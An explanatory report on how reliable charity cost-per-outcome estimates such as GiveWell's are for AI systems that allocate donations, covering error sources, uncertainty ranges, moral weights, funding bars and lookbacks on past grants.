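# How far AI systems can trust cost-per-outcome estimates when they allocate charitable money

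## What a cost-per-outcome estimate is and how AI systems come to use one

A cost-per-outcome estimate is an estimate of how much money a charitable programme needs to produce one unit of some result, such as one death averted or one poor person's income doubled for a year. Charity evaluators calculate these figures so that donors can compare different kinds of programmes. The best known evaluator is GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches programmes in global health and development and directs donors' money to the ones it judges most cost-effective. GiveWell publishes its models and a list of its mistakes, so outsiders can study how its estimates go wrong. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from GiveWell because it is so open, not because its estimates are worse than others'.

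AI systems now come across these figures too. In this report, an allocating agent is any AI system that recommends, decides or carries out the division of charitable money. Suppose a donor gives an allocating agent $10,000 and asks it to do as much good as it can. The agent searches and soon finds something like the table below, which comes from a GiveWell (2021) page last updated in November 2025. Each price in the table is a published estimate, which is the figure an evaluator makes public, usually a single best guess.

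| Programme | Charity | Cost per life saved | Cost per item delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 | $6 per net |
| Malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $4,000 | $7 per child treated |
| Incentives for vaccination | New Incentives | $4,500 | $146 per extra infant vaccinated |
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $3,500 | $2 per child |

GiveWell doesn't regard the charity with the lowest average cost per life in its table as a better place to give than the other three. An agent that took the table literally would give the whole $10,000 to Helen Keller Intl, because vitamin A has the lowest cost per life, and would expect to save 2.9 children. How far the agent should believe the table depends on what went into the numbers.

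### From a six-dollar net to a life

Dividing the cost per life saved by the cost per net, child or infant shows that it takes roughly 900 nets to save a life, or vitamin A for 1,750 children, but only about 31 extra vaccinated infants. GiveWell calls the nets and doses "outputs" and the lives saved "outcomes". It takes many nets to save one life because most children who get a net would have lived without it.

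Fundraisers often blur the difference between the cost of an item and the cost of an outcome. GiveWell (2017) reprints a passage by the philosopher Peter Singer about Nothing But Nets, a campaign that told donors a $10 net could save a life. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had estimated that 100 delivered nets save one child a year and last five years, which works out at $200 per life, twenty times the campaign's figure. Singer pointed out that the $200 estimate still counts nets delivered, although nets protect people only when they are used. An AI agent that gathers figures from charities' websites will find all of these kinds of number, and it has to identify which kind each one is before comparing them.

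An AI system can also produce a misleading figure by combining two sound ones. GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million in its 2025 metrics year and estimates that the programmes it supported will save an additional 86,000 lives. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $5,000 per life, which looks plausible. But this isn't the cost of saving a life, because the $427 million covers all grants, while GiveWell counted lives only for grants that had reduced mortality as a primary outcome.

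### One estimate, step by step

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, includes a simplified model of a net campaign in Uganda run by the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). GiveWell used the model to show what its estimates would look like with ranges, not to give a current price for nets in Uganda.

| Input | Best guess | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
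|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 | $30 |
| Years of effective protection | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Malaria death rate under five | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Share of malaria deaths that nets prevent | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| Added for lives saved at five and older | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Added for higher income later in life | 71% | 37% | 102% |
| Other benefits and downsides | +38% | +26% | +51% |
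| Factors particular to the charity | −4% | −10% | 0% |
| What other funders would have done | −33% | −58% | −14% |
| **Result, as a multiple of cash** | **18x** | **7x** | **27x** |

At $22 per child, a million dollars provides nets for about 45,000 children under five. (GiveWell's table lists both the $22 cost and a total of 65,838 children, but that total would fit a cost of about $15. This calculation uses the $22.) The nets protect each child for two years, which makes about 91,000 child-years. Without the nets, malaria would kill about 545 of these children, at a death rate of 0.6% a year. The nets prevent 51% of those deaths, or roughly 278, so each child's life saved costs about $3,600.

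GiveWell then adds 15% for the older people whose lives nets save, and 71% because children who escape malaria tend to earn more as adults. At this stage, future income makes up more than a third of the benefit, although most donors probably think of the programme as saving lives.

GiveWell then makes three adjustments to the total. The 38% covers side effects, good and bad, that GiveWell can't estimate precisely, and the 4% covers concerns about the particular charity. The 33% cut accounts for the possibility that a government or another donor might have paid for these nets if AMF had not. In that case, AMF's money really paid for whatever the other funder did instead. GiveWell calls this "funging", from fungibility. The 2026 forum post *givewell just announced the biggest grant in its history* reports that, before making that grant, GiveWell believed half of the 92 million nets in question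 would otherwise have had no funder. The other half, presumably, would have had one. Nobody can measure what a government would have done in other circumstances, so the input is a judgement, and in the Uganda model it ranges from a 14% cut to a 58% cut.

The upward and downward adjustments come close to cancelling out, and the model ends at 18x.

### The range and the best guess

GiveWell got the figures of 7x and 27x at the foot of the other two columns by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the result, repeats this many times, and sorts the results. A quarter of them fall below 7x and a quarter above 27x. Multiplying down each column does not give these figures. The 25th percentile column holds the numerically lower value of each input, including cost, where lower is better ($18 a child instead of $22), so it mixes favorable and unfavorable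 values.

So half of the probability lies outside a range whose top is almost four times its bottom, even though the programme is one of the better studied in global health. The percentiles also reflect GiveWell researchers' own beliefs about each input. The researchers chose not to use the trials' confidence intervals because those leave out doubts about whether a study's design was sound, and because many inputs, such as the funging cut, have no confidence interval.

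The single figure in the first column is a "best guess". Because GiveWell aims to do the most good in expectation, every input should in theory be a mean, the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely value, as "best guess" would ordinarily suggest. The difference matters most when a programme has a small chance of being enormously good. Suppose a programme has a 90% chance of being worth 5x and a 10% chance of being worth 95x. Its most likely value and its median are both 5x, but its mean is 14x. A funder who backs a hundred unrelated programmes like this should use 14x, because that is about what they can expect overall if the probabilities are right. Each programme still has a 90% chance of turning out worse than its estimate.

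GiveWell gave as one reason for recording ranges that people who fill in spreadsheets don't reliably think in means. Recording a range would push researchers to ask whether their best guess was really a mean or was actually a median. An agent allocating money can't tell from the number 18 alone whether the estimate is a mean or a median.

### The multiple of cash

The "x" in 18x means "times as much good per dollar as the evaluator's cash-transfer benchmark". On this scale, a dollar for nets in Uganda does as much good as $18 given to very poor people to spend as they like.

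GiveWell (2026) defines the benchmark by what cash does for a person living on $2.15 a day, the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set it. Doubling that person's consumption counts as one unit of value. A dollar of cash buys about 0.003 units, so a unit costs something like $330. (GiveWell changed the way it calculates the benchmark in November 2025, but kept the value about the same.)

Converting deaths averted into these units takes a moral judgement. In an older illustration, GiveWell put the cost of averting a young child's death with nets at about $7,000 and the cost of doubling a household's consumption for a year at about $1,200. Nets are the better buy if a child's life is worth more than about six such doublings, and no trial could show whether it is. GiveWell calls the exchange rates it uses between outcomes "moral weights". The Uganda model doesn't show its weight for a child's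 life, but we can estimate it. At 18x, a million dollars yields about 54,000 units of value, and spreading those over the deaths averted and other benefits above implies that one child's life counts for roughly 100 units.

A donor may well disagree with GiveWell's weights, and GiveWell offers a tool for trying others. An agent that copies 18x into its own ranking has adopted GiveWell's weights for the donor, most likely without the agent or the donor noticing.

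### The funding bar

GiveWell uses the multiple mainly to decide whether to make a grant. Its funding bar is the lowest multiple it will normally fund. In 2025 the bar was 8x, and GiveWell estimates that the $418 million it approved that year, in 131 grants, averaged about 16x. As of May 2026, the bar is 6x.

GiveWell lowered its bar because it now expects more money, not because the programmes got worse. It sets the bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it. A programme at 7x would normally have missed out in 2025 but can get a grant in 2026 without having changed. The bar therefore depends on the supply of money as much as on the programmes, and an agent that has memorised "8x" from older text is applying a rule that GiveWell has dropped. Other funders use different units. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that funds many of GiveWell's recommendations,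 recently lowered its bar for global health from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, but that figure is on a different scale from GiveWell's 6x, so the two can't be compared directly.

GiveWell describes its estimates as "extremely rough". It says its process is mainly meant to establish whether a programme clears its bar for funding, rather than to distinguish between programmes above that bar. This is probably the most important thing for the builder of an allocating agent to know about the estimates, because an agent is likely to start by ranking programmes from highest to lowest.

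An average cost per life can also hide large differences in what each dollar achieves. The costs per life in the first table are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500 because GiveWell doesn't think its models can resolve differences of a few hundred dollars. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to the same charity for the same malaria medicine, one for Borno in Nigeria at about $3,500 per life and one for Togo at $6,500. Costs can also change as a charity receives more money. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that can spend its first $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life, and its next $2 million in milder areas at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but donations made after the first $1 million has come in save lives at $8,000 each.

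A small donor's choice may not decide which programme grows. If GiveWell was going to fill the vitamin A programme's funding gap (the amount the programme can use before further money does less good) and a donor gives $50 first, GiveWell has $50 more to spend on nets. An agent that carefully ranked vitamin A above nets could therefore still end up funding nets.

### Advice, research and paying

AI systems come to handle cost-per-outcome estimates when people delegate giving to them. People can delegate to different degrees, and current examples of each degree look quite different.

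AI systems are least involved when they only give advice. A donor asks an assistant where to give and then makes the gift in the usual way. *Agentic Donations* (Holt, 2026), a guide from the fundraising software company Donorbox, already tells charities to prepare for this because AI is changing how donors find and support nonprofits. The guide is a vendor's description of the market, and it gives no reason to think that assistants weigh cost per life saved when they name a charity.

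An AI system used for research works on the estimates themselves. For example, researchers at GiveWell, a fast-growing organization that is granting more than $1 billion this year according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (November 2026), said in a recent podcast episode that their current projects include an AI tool that checks GiveWell's work for errors. This is the example closest to cost-effectiveness, because an error the tool catches could change a multiple and therefore a grant, although the tool doesn't allocate money itself.

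AI agents can also handle the payment. *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity* (Lake, 2026), published by UK Fundraising on 1 December 2026, describes a September gift to Trussell, an anti-poverty charity. Trussell says it was the first UK donation made entirely through an AI agent. The payments company GoCardless built the agent for Trussell as part of a testing programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. In a chat, the agent explained Trussell's work and offered monthly amounts of £5, £10 or £15. The donor picked an amount, typed in bank details and authorised a Direct Debit. Civil Society's *UK’s first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell* gives much the same account.

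"Made entirely through an AI agent" is accurate, then, but the agent decided nothing, because it worked for only one charity and the donor set the amount. An agent in another British trial, which Lake contrasts with this one, had more freedom. It bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's under a standing mandate with spending limits.

None of the three examples shows an AI system choosing where money goes by cost-effectiveness. The Trussell agent only made payments, GiveWell's tool checks estimates for people who then decide, and the Donorbox guide is about how charities can be found. But the examples do show that one system can work through a cost-effectiveness model and another can pay within limits that a person set in advance. An agent that fully handled allocation would do both.

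### How much money is coming

The sums that such agents might one day handle or advise on are growing quickly, and much of the growth comes from AI companies. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported for Axios in October that Anthropic plans a public benefit fund holding 5% of its shares, which would be worth $100 billion if the company goes public at a value of $2 trillion. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. These are pledges and paper values, and neither sum is earmarked for the kind of programme GiveWell studies. Still, 1% of the two together would be $2.3 billion, more than five times what GiveWell granted in 2025.

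Some AI wealth has already been pledged for bed nets. *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) names AMF as the recipient. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations now total $4.5 billion over three years, partly because it expects many more donors soon. Coefficient Giving has also warned that much of the future money depends on very volatile assets and may never materialise.

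Reid notes that more funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of the next grant, because the best opportunities are funded first. GiveWell also expects its future grants to do less per dollar than its past ones, and thinks the decline could be quick if funding rises quickly. If funding does rise, an agent that uses a table of 2022–2024 averages to allocate money in 2027 should expect each life saved to cost more than the table shows, even if GiveWell got every input right.

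## What can be wrong inside an estimate

Every evaluator gets some inputs wrong. These errors have different causes, and a remedy for one kind can be useless against another, so it makes sense to sort them before trying to correct any. For example, more data will fix bad luck in a small sample, but it won't help if the study's method was biased or if the donor cares more about income than the evaluator does.

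| Kind of error | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chance pushes a measurement up or down | More data, or pulling the figure toward similar cases |
| Bias | The method pushes results in one direction | A better study, or a discount on that input |
| Failure to carry over | A true result from one trial doesn't hold elsewhere | Facts about who will deliver the programme and who will use it |
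| Wrong counterfactual | The evaluator misjudges what would have happened anyway | Asking other funders, and checking afterwards |
| Model error | The evaluator leaves something out or links inputs wrongly | Outside critics, a second model, spreading the money |
| Value judgement | Donor and evaluator weigh outcomes differently | Recalculating with the donor's weights |

A value judgement in an estimate isn't strictly an error, but a donor who doesn't know about it can still fund the wrong thing.

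### Noise taken at face value

In its 2023 paper on uncertainty, GiveWell admitted to two cases in which it had put raw data into its models without enough suspicion.

Some mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide in bed nets, so GiveWell cuts the estimated benefit of nets further where resistance is worse. Researchers measure resistance by exposing mosquitoes to insecticide and counting how many die. In many countries, the share that die ranges from 0% to 100% across tests. GiveWell averaged the tests for each country and used the average without adjusting it, which gave a 59% cut for Chad and a 14% cut for neighboring Nigeria.

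On those figures, a net keeps 41% of its value in Chad and 86% in Nigeria, so this input alone made Nigerian nets look more than twice as good. GiveWell thinks the gap is mostly noise and may have led it to direct money away from Chad. It planned either to adopt a published statistical model that uses neighbouring countries' results to help estimate each country's figure, or to pull each figure toward the regional average. GiveWell had already updated the Chad adjustment once, in August 2022, so a recently revised figure may still be noisy.

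The other case concerns the rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against one cause of fatal diarrhoea. To value it, GiveWell needed to know what share of diarrhoea deaths rotavirus causes. It divided rotavirus deaths by all diarrhoea deaths, using counts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which models disease burdens around the world. Rotavirus accounted for 195 of 11,546 deaths (2%) in Bihar, India, and 3,857 of 10,839 (36%) in Bauchi, Nigeria.

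GiveWell found the Indian figure implausible and pointed to a trial in India in which the vaccine cut severe rotavirus illness by 54%. That result measures how well the vaccine works against rotavirus, not how much diarrhoea rotavirus causes. But infants given a placebo in that trial had 76 severe rotavirus cases in 2,360 child-years, about 3 per 100 infants a year, so the virus was not rare.

This second case may not be noise in the strict sense. Bayelsa, another Nigerian state, had only 123 diarrhoea deaths in the data, yet its rotavirus share was 32%, close to Bauchi's. Chance would be more likely to produce an odd result there than in Bihar, which had the most deaths of the three states. A quirk in how IHME assigns causes of death in India seems at least as likely an explanation, and if so, more data of the same kind would repeat the mistake.

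Correcting the rotavirus share would probably not change GiveWell's final estimates much, because the rotavirus vaccine provides only a fraction of the benefit of childhood immunisation. GiveWell still concluded more generally that dividing data more finely by age, region and disease increases the risk of selecting on noise.

### Bias in the studies

Noise is as likely to make a programme look worse as better, whereas bias shifts estimates in one direction, usually upward in published research. A small study can often reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect by chance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published effects tend to be too large.

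Published studies can overstate an effect, and behavioural "nudges" are a well-measured example. Collins's *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, quotes a 2022 comparison by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. The average nudge raised take-up by 33.4% relative to the control group in academic journals, but by only 8.0% in 126 trials run by two American "Nudge Units", which apply such methods in practice. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference.

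Founders Pledge, another organisation that evaluates charities, tried to turn this kind of evidence into a rule of thumb. Its *Replicability and Generalisability* suggests multiplying the effect from a typical study by 0.5 to 0.6, though this varies a lot. Heavily studied programmes such as bed nets need a smaller discount.

GiveWell's largest discount of this sort is on deworming. One long-running trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult incomes by 10%. GiveWell cuts that by 87%, to about 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and because the effects on schooling look too small to produce so much extra income. This discount is an input adjustment, meaning it applies to one number inside the model. GiveWell says it doesn't know whether 87% is right, since nobody can observe the true effect.

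### From the trial to somewhere else

A sound trial can still mislead, because the next programme will have different staff and serve different people. To measure how much this matters, the economist Eva Vivalt examined how well the result of one study predicts the result of another study of the same type of programme and the same outcome. Vivalt used 15,024 effect estimates that her research organisation, AidGrade, collected from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, including bed nets, deworming, cash transfers and microfinance.

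The results of impact evaluations do not generalize very well. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that effects varied widely. According to Collins, using one study to predict the direction of another's effect gives the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and a naive prediction of the effect's size is likely to be wrong by about 249%.

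Vivalt's (2019) slides on the same research define the second number as the root mean squared error divided by the average effect, and the measure came to 215% at that stage. Squaring the errors gives extra weight to the largest ones, and dividing by the average effect makes the ratio enormous for any programme whose average effect is close to zero. *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*, an interview with Vivalt (Vivalt, Wiblin and Harris, 2018), reports that the typical result differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. If earlier studies of an education programme average a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, the next result is as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 1 as inside it. This figure is probably more useful for someone choosing a programme, because it describes the size of a typical error.

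The sample behind these predictions is also smaller than 15,024, because predicting one study from another requires at least two papers on the same programme and outcome. In the 2019 version, that left 649 results from 277 papers.

Some programmes are much more predictable than others. In the slides, Vivalt listed only a few combinations of programme and outcome for which one could predict the direction of the effect correctly at least 90% of the time, and bed nets against malaria was one of them. For microfinance and financial literacy training, predictions were barely better than chance for most outcomes. So an agent should worry less about unpredictability for nets than for most things it might fund. Larger trials wouldn't have solved the problem, because sampling error made up only 9% of the variation Vivalt observed.

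In a comment under the forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, Vivalt reported that geography explained little or none of the variation in the AidGrade data. She argued that people pay too much attention to where a study took place and too little to how the programme was run. The published paper found smaller effects when governments ran programmes than when charities or academics did, even after accounting for sample size.

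Later work on schooling suggests the same. In *Implementation Matters*, Angrist and Meager pooled trials of targeted instruction, in which schools group children by what they already know instead of by grade. The trials covered nearly 75,000 students. Effects ranged from 0.07 to 0.78 standard deviations, and take-up ranged from 8% to 90%. Volunteer-led programmes raised scores by an average of 0.24 standard deviations among all the children offered them, but by 0.76 among the children they reached. Among the children reached, the differences between the volunteer-led trials nearly disappeared. Angrist and Meager then ran a new trial in Botswana, where classes that followed the method more closely gained up to 0.22 standard deviations more.

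Angrist and Meager treat the effect a programme achieves as its potential effect multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for how well it was carried out. If that holds more widely, Vivalt's result is less discouraging than it looks, because much of the unpredictability comes from something measurable. But the evidence is a handful of trials of one method, and Angrist co-founded the charity that delivers it in Botswana. An agent would also have to forecast the take-up. *From Local to Global* (2019) offers some support from a different subject. It studied how the sexes of a family's children affect later births and parents' work across many countries and years, and found wide variation that traits of the people and the place could partly explain.

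An estimate from a pilot can overstate what a programme will achieve when it expands. *Interpolating and Extrapolating Impact Estimates* (Labarta, Lybbert and colleagues, 2025), a review for the agricultural research network CGIAR, describes a Kenyan experiment with teachers on fixed-term contracts. Pupils learned more when an international charity hired the teachers, but no more than usual when the government hired them on identical contracts. In Bangladesh, loans to help people migrate for seasonal work raised migration by 25 to 40 percentage points in a pilot but by only 12 percent at scale, where loan officers favoured borrowers who were likely to repay over those who would gain most from migrating. Most of the programmes in the review still did some good when they grew, but usually less. An AI system that allocates money pays for expansion, so it should ask what the programme would achieve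 at the larger scale.

Local data can be badly biased, so an agent shouldn't use it alone. But Pritchett (2023) argues that the average of rigorous trials from other countries doesn't necessarily predict a country's result better than that country's own biased figures do. Which is better depends on whether the bias is larger than the differences between countries, which the agent has to check.

### What would have happened anyway

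A programme's benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so a small error about the latter can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a charity pays parents to vaccinate 100 infants, and the evaluator believes 70 would have been vaccinated anyway. The evaluator then credits the charity with 30 extra vaccinations. If 80 would actually have been vaccinated anyway, the charity added only 20. Correcting this ten-point error cuts the estimated benefit by a third and raises the cost per extra vaccinated infant by half.

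Evaluators revise such baselines often. In one January 2023 model update, GiveWell (2023) changed its figure for how many infants would get vaccinated without New Incentives and its adjustment for what other funders would do about nets, which is the "funging" cut in the Uganda model. If that cut acts as a simple multiplier, lowering it from the best guess of 33% to the low end of its range raises the estimate from 18x to about 23x, and raising it to the high end reduces the estimate to about 11x. A better trial of nets would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about what other funders will do.

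### How errors multiply

Most inputs to a cost-effectiveness estimate multiply together, so their errors do too. The combined error is easier to work out in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

Take four inputs, each with an error spread of 0.3 on the natural log scale. (The error spread is the standard deviation of the gap between an estimate and the true value.) A spread of 0.3 means that each input is typically off by a factor of about 1.35, which doesn't sound too bad. If the errors are independent, the spread of the product is

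√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = √0.36 = 0.6

and e^0.6 is about 1.8. An estimate of 18x could then easily be 10x or 33x in truth. The Uganda model is less certain than this example. Its middle half runs from 7x to 27x, and if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, that implies a spread of about 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 either way.

Independent errors partly cancel, since one input may be too high while another is too low, but biases in the same direction compound. If the true values of three multiplied inputs are each 70% of the recorded ones, the true result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, of the estimate. A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time might accept each of them, but correcting all three would lower an estimate of 18x to about 6x, which is below GiveWell's 2025 funding bar of 8x.

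Errors can also be correlated even if they are not all biased. For example, the same weak health records may supply both the death rate and the coverage figure. If the four errors in the example had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the spread would rise from 0.6 to about 0.95. If they always moved together, it would be 1.2, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3, so an analyst who assumes the errors are independent will publish a range that is too narrow.

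### What a Monte Carlo simulation misses

A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one GiveWell ran for the Uganda nets, can show how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters and which inputs matter most. But every run uses the same model, so if the analyst left out a cost or wrongly assumed that two inputs were independent, every run contains the mistake. The simulated range doesn't reveal this kind of mistake, which is called model error.

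GiveWell made this type of mistake in its deworming estimate by treating the income gains from deworming as constant over time. In 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the gains should fade. GiveWell accepted much of the argument, guessed that the correction would lower its estimate by 10% to 30%, and thought this would have affected $2 million to $8 million of funding. If the right correction was 20%, every value in a simulation of the old model would have been 25% too high, no matter how wide the range of values was or how many times the simulation ran.

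The critique helped prompt GiveWell to hold a contest for criticism of its models, which drew 49 entries and about 100 suggestions. Several entrants objected to the way GiveWell calculated deaths in its bed-net model. GiveWell replied that the calculation did have a problem, though none of them had identified it precisely. It said it had known for some time that the calculation was poorly structured but hadn't yet published the fix.

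Even when the model is right, the way an analyst combines uncertain numbers can change the answer. A reader's comment under GiveWell's announcement of the winners gives an example. A text-message reminder about vaccination is certain to be worth $2, but it might cost $0.10 or $1 to send, with equal probability. Averaging the two costs first gives $0.55, and dividing $2 by that gives $3.60 of value per dollar spent. Dividing first gives $20 per dollar at the lower cost and $2 at the higher one, for an average of $11. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between a tenth of a cent and $1, dividing first gives an average of $13.80.

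For a donor with a fixed budget who thinks the two costs equally likely, the correct expected value is 11. The commenter thought none of the three answers should inspire confidence, and that seems right too, because nearly all of the 11 comes from the possibility that messages are cheap. Finding out what messages cost would be worth more than any further calculation.

Ranges from different models aren't necessarily comparable, either. GiveWell notes that analysts may quantify a larger share of the uncertainty for some programmes than for others. A range can be narrow because the evidence is strong or because the analyst put ranges on only a few inputs.

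### Where evaluators disagree

Two evaluators who agree on all the facts can still publish different multiples because they value outcomes differently. Coefficient Giving has compared its methods with GiveWell's twice, in 2022 and 2025, by having each organisation assess a sample of the other's grants.

Two cost-effectiveness estimates can agree closely on the total while disagreeing about what goes into it. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that GiveWell was more sceptical of evidence than Coefficient Giving and made more explicit downward adjustments, for instance for results that might not carry over to other settings. GiveWell also counted more secondary benefits, such as the extra income that follows from better health. In 2022 these differences nearly offset each other, and Coefficient Giving's methods put the cost-effectiveness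 of the same grants at 1.18 times GiveWell's estimate.

In the 2025 comparison, the two evaluators still agreed closely on GiveWell's grants, with a ratio of 1.11. On Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more policy work and research with a small chance of a large success, the ratio was about 3, up from 1.27 in 2022. Different researchers had looked at different grants, so Coefficient Giving couldn't isolate the cause. But it makes sense that evaluators would disagree more when they have to guess how likely a policy campaign is to succeed than when trials constrain their estimates. Coefficient Giving now uses a factor of 1.6 to convert between the two evaluators' estimates.

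Most of that is disagreement about evidence and method. The pure value judgement is smaller. Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health, relative to income, than GiveWell does. This raises the value of a programme with 77% of its benefits in health, which is Coefficient Giving's figure for GiveWell's portfolio, by 19%, and leaves the value of a programme that only raises incomes unchanged. If two such programmes tied at 10x under GiveWell's weights, they would come out at 11.9x and 10x under Coefficient Giving's, on the same facts. In the other direction, an entry in GiveWell's contest by Trevor Woolley and Ethan Ligon argued that GiveWell's weights undervalue giving money to the poor.

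### Questions to answer before using a figure

An agent can't audit every model, but it can answer a few questions about an estimate before using it.

- When did the evaluator calculate it? GiveWell had already published a fifth version of its 2022 model by early August of that year, so "GiveWell's 2022 estimate" doesn't identify a number.
- What place does it describe, and who ran the programme there? An average for a country may be wrong for a state within it, and a result from a charity's pilot may be wrong for a government.
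- What is the unit? In December 2025, 9x on GiveWell's scale was worth roughly 2,000x on Coefficient Giving's. An agent that compared the bare numbers would be out by a factor of more than 200.
- Where did the important inputs come from? Someone may have measured them, modelled them or guessed them. GiveWell regards raw data taken at face value as a telltale sign of too little scepticism.
- What adjustments does it already include? GiveWell keeps only 74% of the effect that trials found for vitamin A supplements. An agent that then applies Founders Pledge's 0.5 to GiveWell's finished estimate has discounted the same trials twice, and may turn down a good programme as a result.

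## How far published estimates have moved when rechecked

GiveWell has re-estimated the value of some of its past grants using what it has learned since. It calls each of these reviews a lookback, and it compares the grant's results with what GiveWell predicted. GiveWell had not formally evaluated its past grants before 2025, so the record is short. The table below lists the main cases, with some older revisions at the bottom. A ratio above 1 means the programme now looks better than it did at first.

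| Programme | First estimate | Later finding | Ratio | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination incentives, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 | Cost per child fell by half |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 | Less deficiency, and more children covered anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers | 5 million users | 2 million | 0.3 to 0.4 | Biased monitoring |
| Bed nets, DR Congo | 15x | About the same | About 1 | Survey data fit the model |
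| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | More clinics stock the drug | 48% rose to 90% | About 1 | Unclear who caused the rise |
| Cash transfers (GiveDirectly) | 1x | 3x to 4x | 3 to 4 | Fuller count of the benefits |
| Therapy for depression (StrongMinds) | 12x cash | 3.7x, then about 5x | 0.4 | Reanalysis of the evidence |
| Deworming, in a 2006 reference work | $3.41 per healthy year | $326 | 0.01 | Spreadsheet errors |
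| Vaccine logistics, Mozambique (VillageReach) | Under $1,000 per death averted | No firm figure | None | Vaccination rose elsewhere too |

### Vaccination incentives at half the price

New Incentives pays parents in northern Nigeria small sums when they bring infants for routine vaccines. In 2020 GiveWell directed $16.8 million to it for work in three states and expected the grant to avert about 4,300 deaths, with a cost-effectiveness of 11x. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) revises those estimates to about 7,900 deaths and 25x.

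Most of the gain came from a lower cost per child. GiveWell had expected to spend $38 per child and enroll 440,000 children, but New Incentives enrolled about 910,000 at $18 each. GiveWell credits economies of scale, the charity's own savings and the fall of the Nigerian currency, which meant each dollar bought more. It hasn't worked out how much each factor contributed, which matters for the next grant because the cost in dollars could rise again if the currency recovers.

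One input became less favourable. GiveWell had assumed that 67% of the children would have got their vaccines without the programme. It now thinks 76% would have, which cuts the estimated number of extra vaccinations by more than a quarter.

Other inputs rose because GiveWell changed its model, rather than because of new observations from the programme. It raised its estimate of an unvaccinated child's risk of dying from a vaccine-preventable disease before age five from 4.4% to 6.1%. Part of the increase comes from assuming that for each death vaccines prevent directly, they prevent another 0.75 deaths from other causes, up from 0.5. GiveWell says it is highly uncertain about this assumption.

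So the 7,900 is still a modelled estimate. Nobody has measured whether fewer children died, and GiveWell still takes the programme's effect on vaccination from a trial that ended in 2020.

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) also had to be rechecked. The July 2025 version covered all $120 million that GiveWell had directed to New Incentives and estimated that the programme had averted about 27,000 deaths, compared with 17,000 under the original assumptions. An outside critic did a quick calculation and thought 27,000 was about twice what was plausible. The critic started from the 1.5 million enrolled children that GiveWell had mentioned and kept the 19% who would not otherwise have been vaccinated, or 285,000. Vaccines would have had to save nearly one in ten of these children to avert 27,000 deaths, and the critic thought one in twenty was already generous.

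GiveWell replied that 1.5 million was a single year's enrollment, and that $120 million would cover about 6.3 million children between 2020 and 2026. With 6.3 million children, the critic's method allows for as many as 60,000 deaths averted.

The critic had thought GiveWell's estimate was too high. The objection failed, but it led GiveWell staff to recheck the estimate and find a different mistake. They had used the costs they forecast when making the grants instead of the lower costs that New Incentives actually paid. Correcting this raised the estimate for the $120 million from 27,000 deaths averted to 45,000. GiveWell also decided that counting money New Incentives hadn't yet spent had been misleading, and rewrote the page around the first grant.

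GiveWell had also made 21 forecasts about its grants to New Incentives, each with a probability, and judged that it got 8 right. A stricter test averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. GiveWell's forecasts score about 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Several of the forecasts overlap, so they amount to fewer than 21 independent tests. None of them concerned enrollment, which turned out to be about double what GiveWell had expected.

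### Vitamin A delivered as planned

In 2021 GiveWell directed $7.5 million to Helen Keller Intl to expand vitamin A campaigns in Nigeria. Over the first two years, the charity delivered about 11 million supplements, as GiveWell had expected, but reached roughly 2.5 million children instead of the expected 2.75 million.

GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* nevertheless cuts the expected deaths averted in those two years from 2,200 to about 450. Two inputs explain most of the drop:

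- GiveWell had thought that 25% of young children in Nigeria lacked vitamin A. After a newer national survey, it puts the share at about 14%.
- It had guessed that 5% of children would get supplements without Helen Keller, and used the same guess for every country where the charity worked. It now thinks about 45% would have got them in the states it funded.

GiveWell says that either change alone cuts the estimate by about 45%. Together they would reduce the original 24x to about 7x. Other changes, including a lower chance that another funder would have paid, partly offset this, and the national estimate is now about 9x. Estimates for the five states covered by the grant range from 2x to 11x, and only two reach the 8x bar that GiveWell applied.

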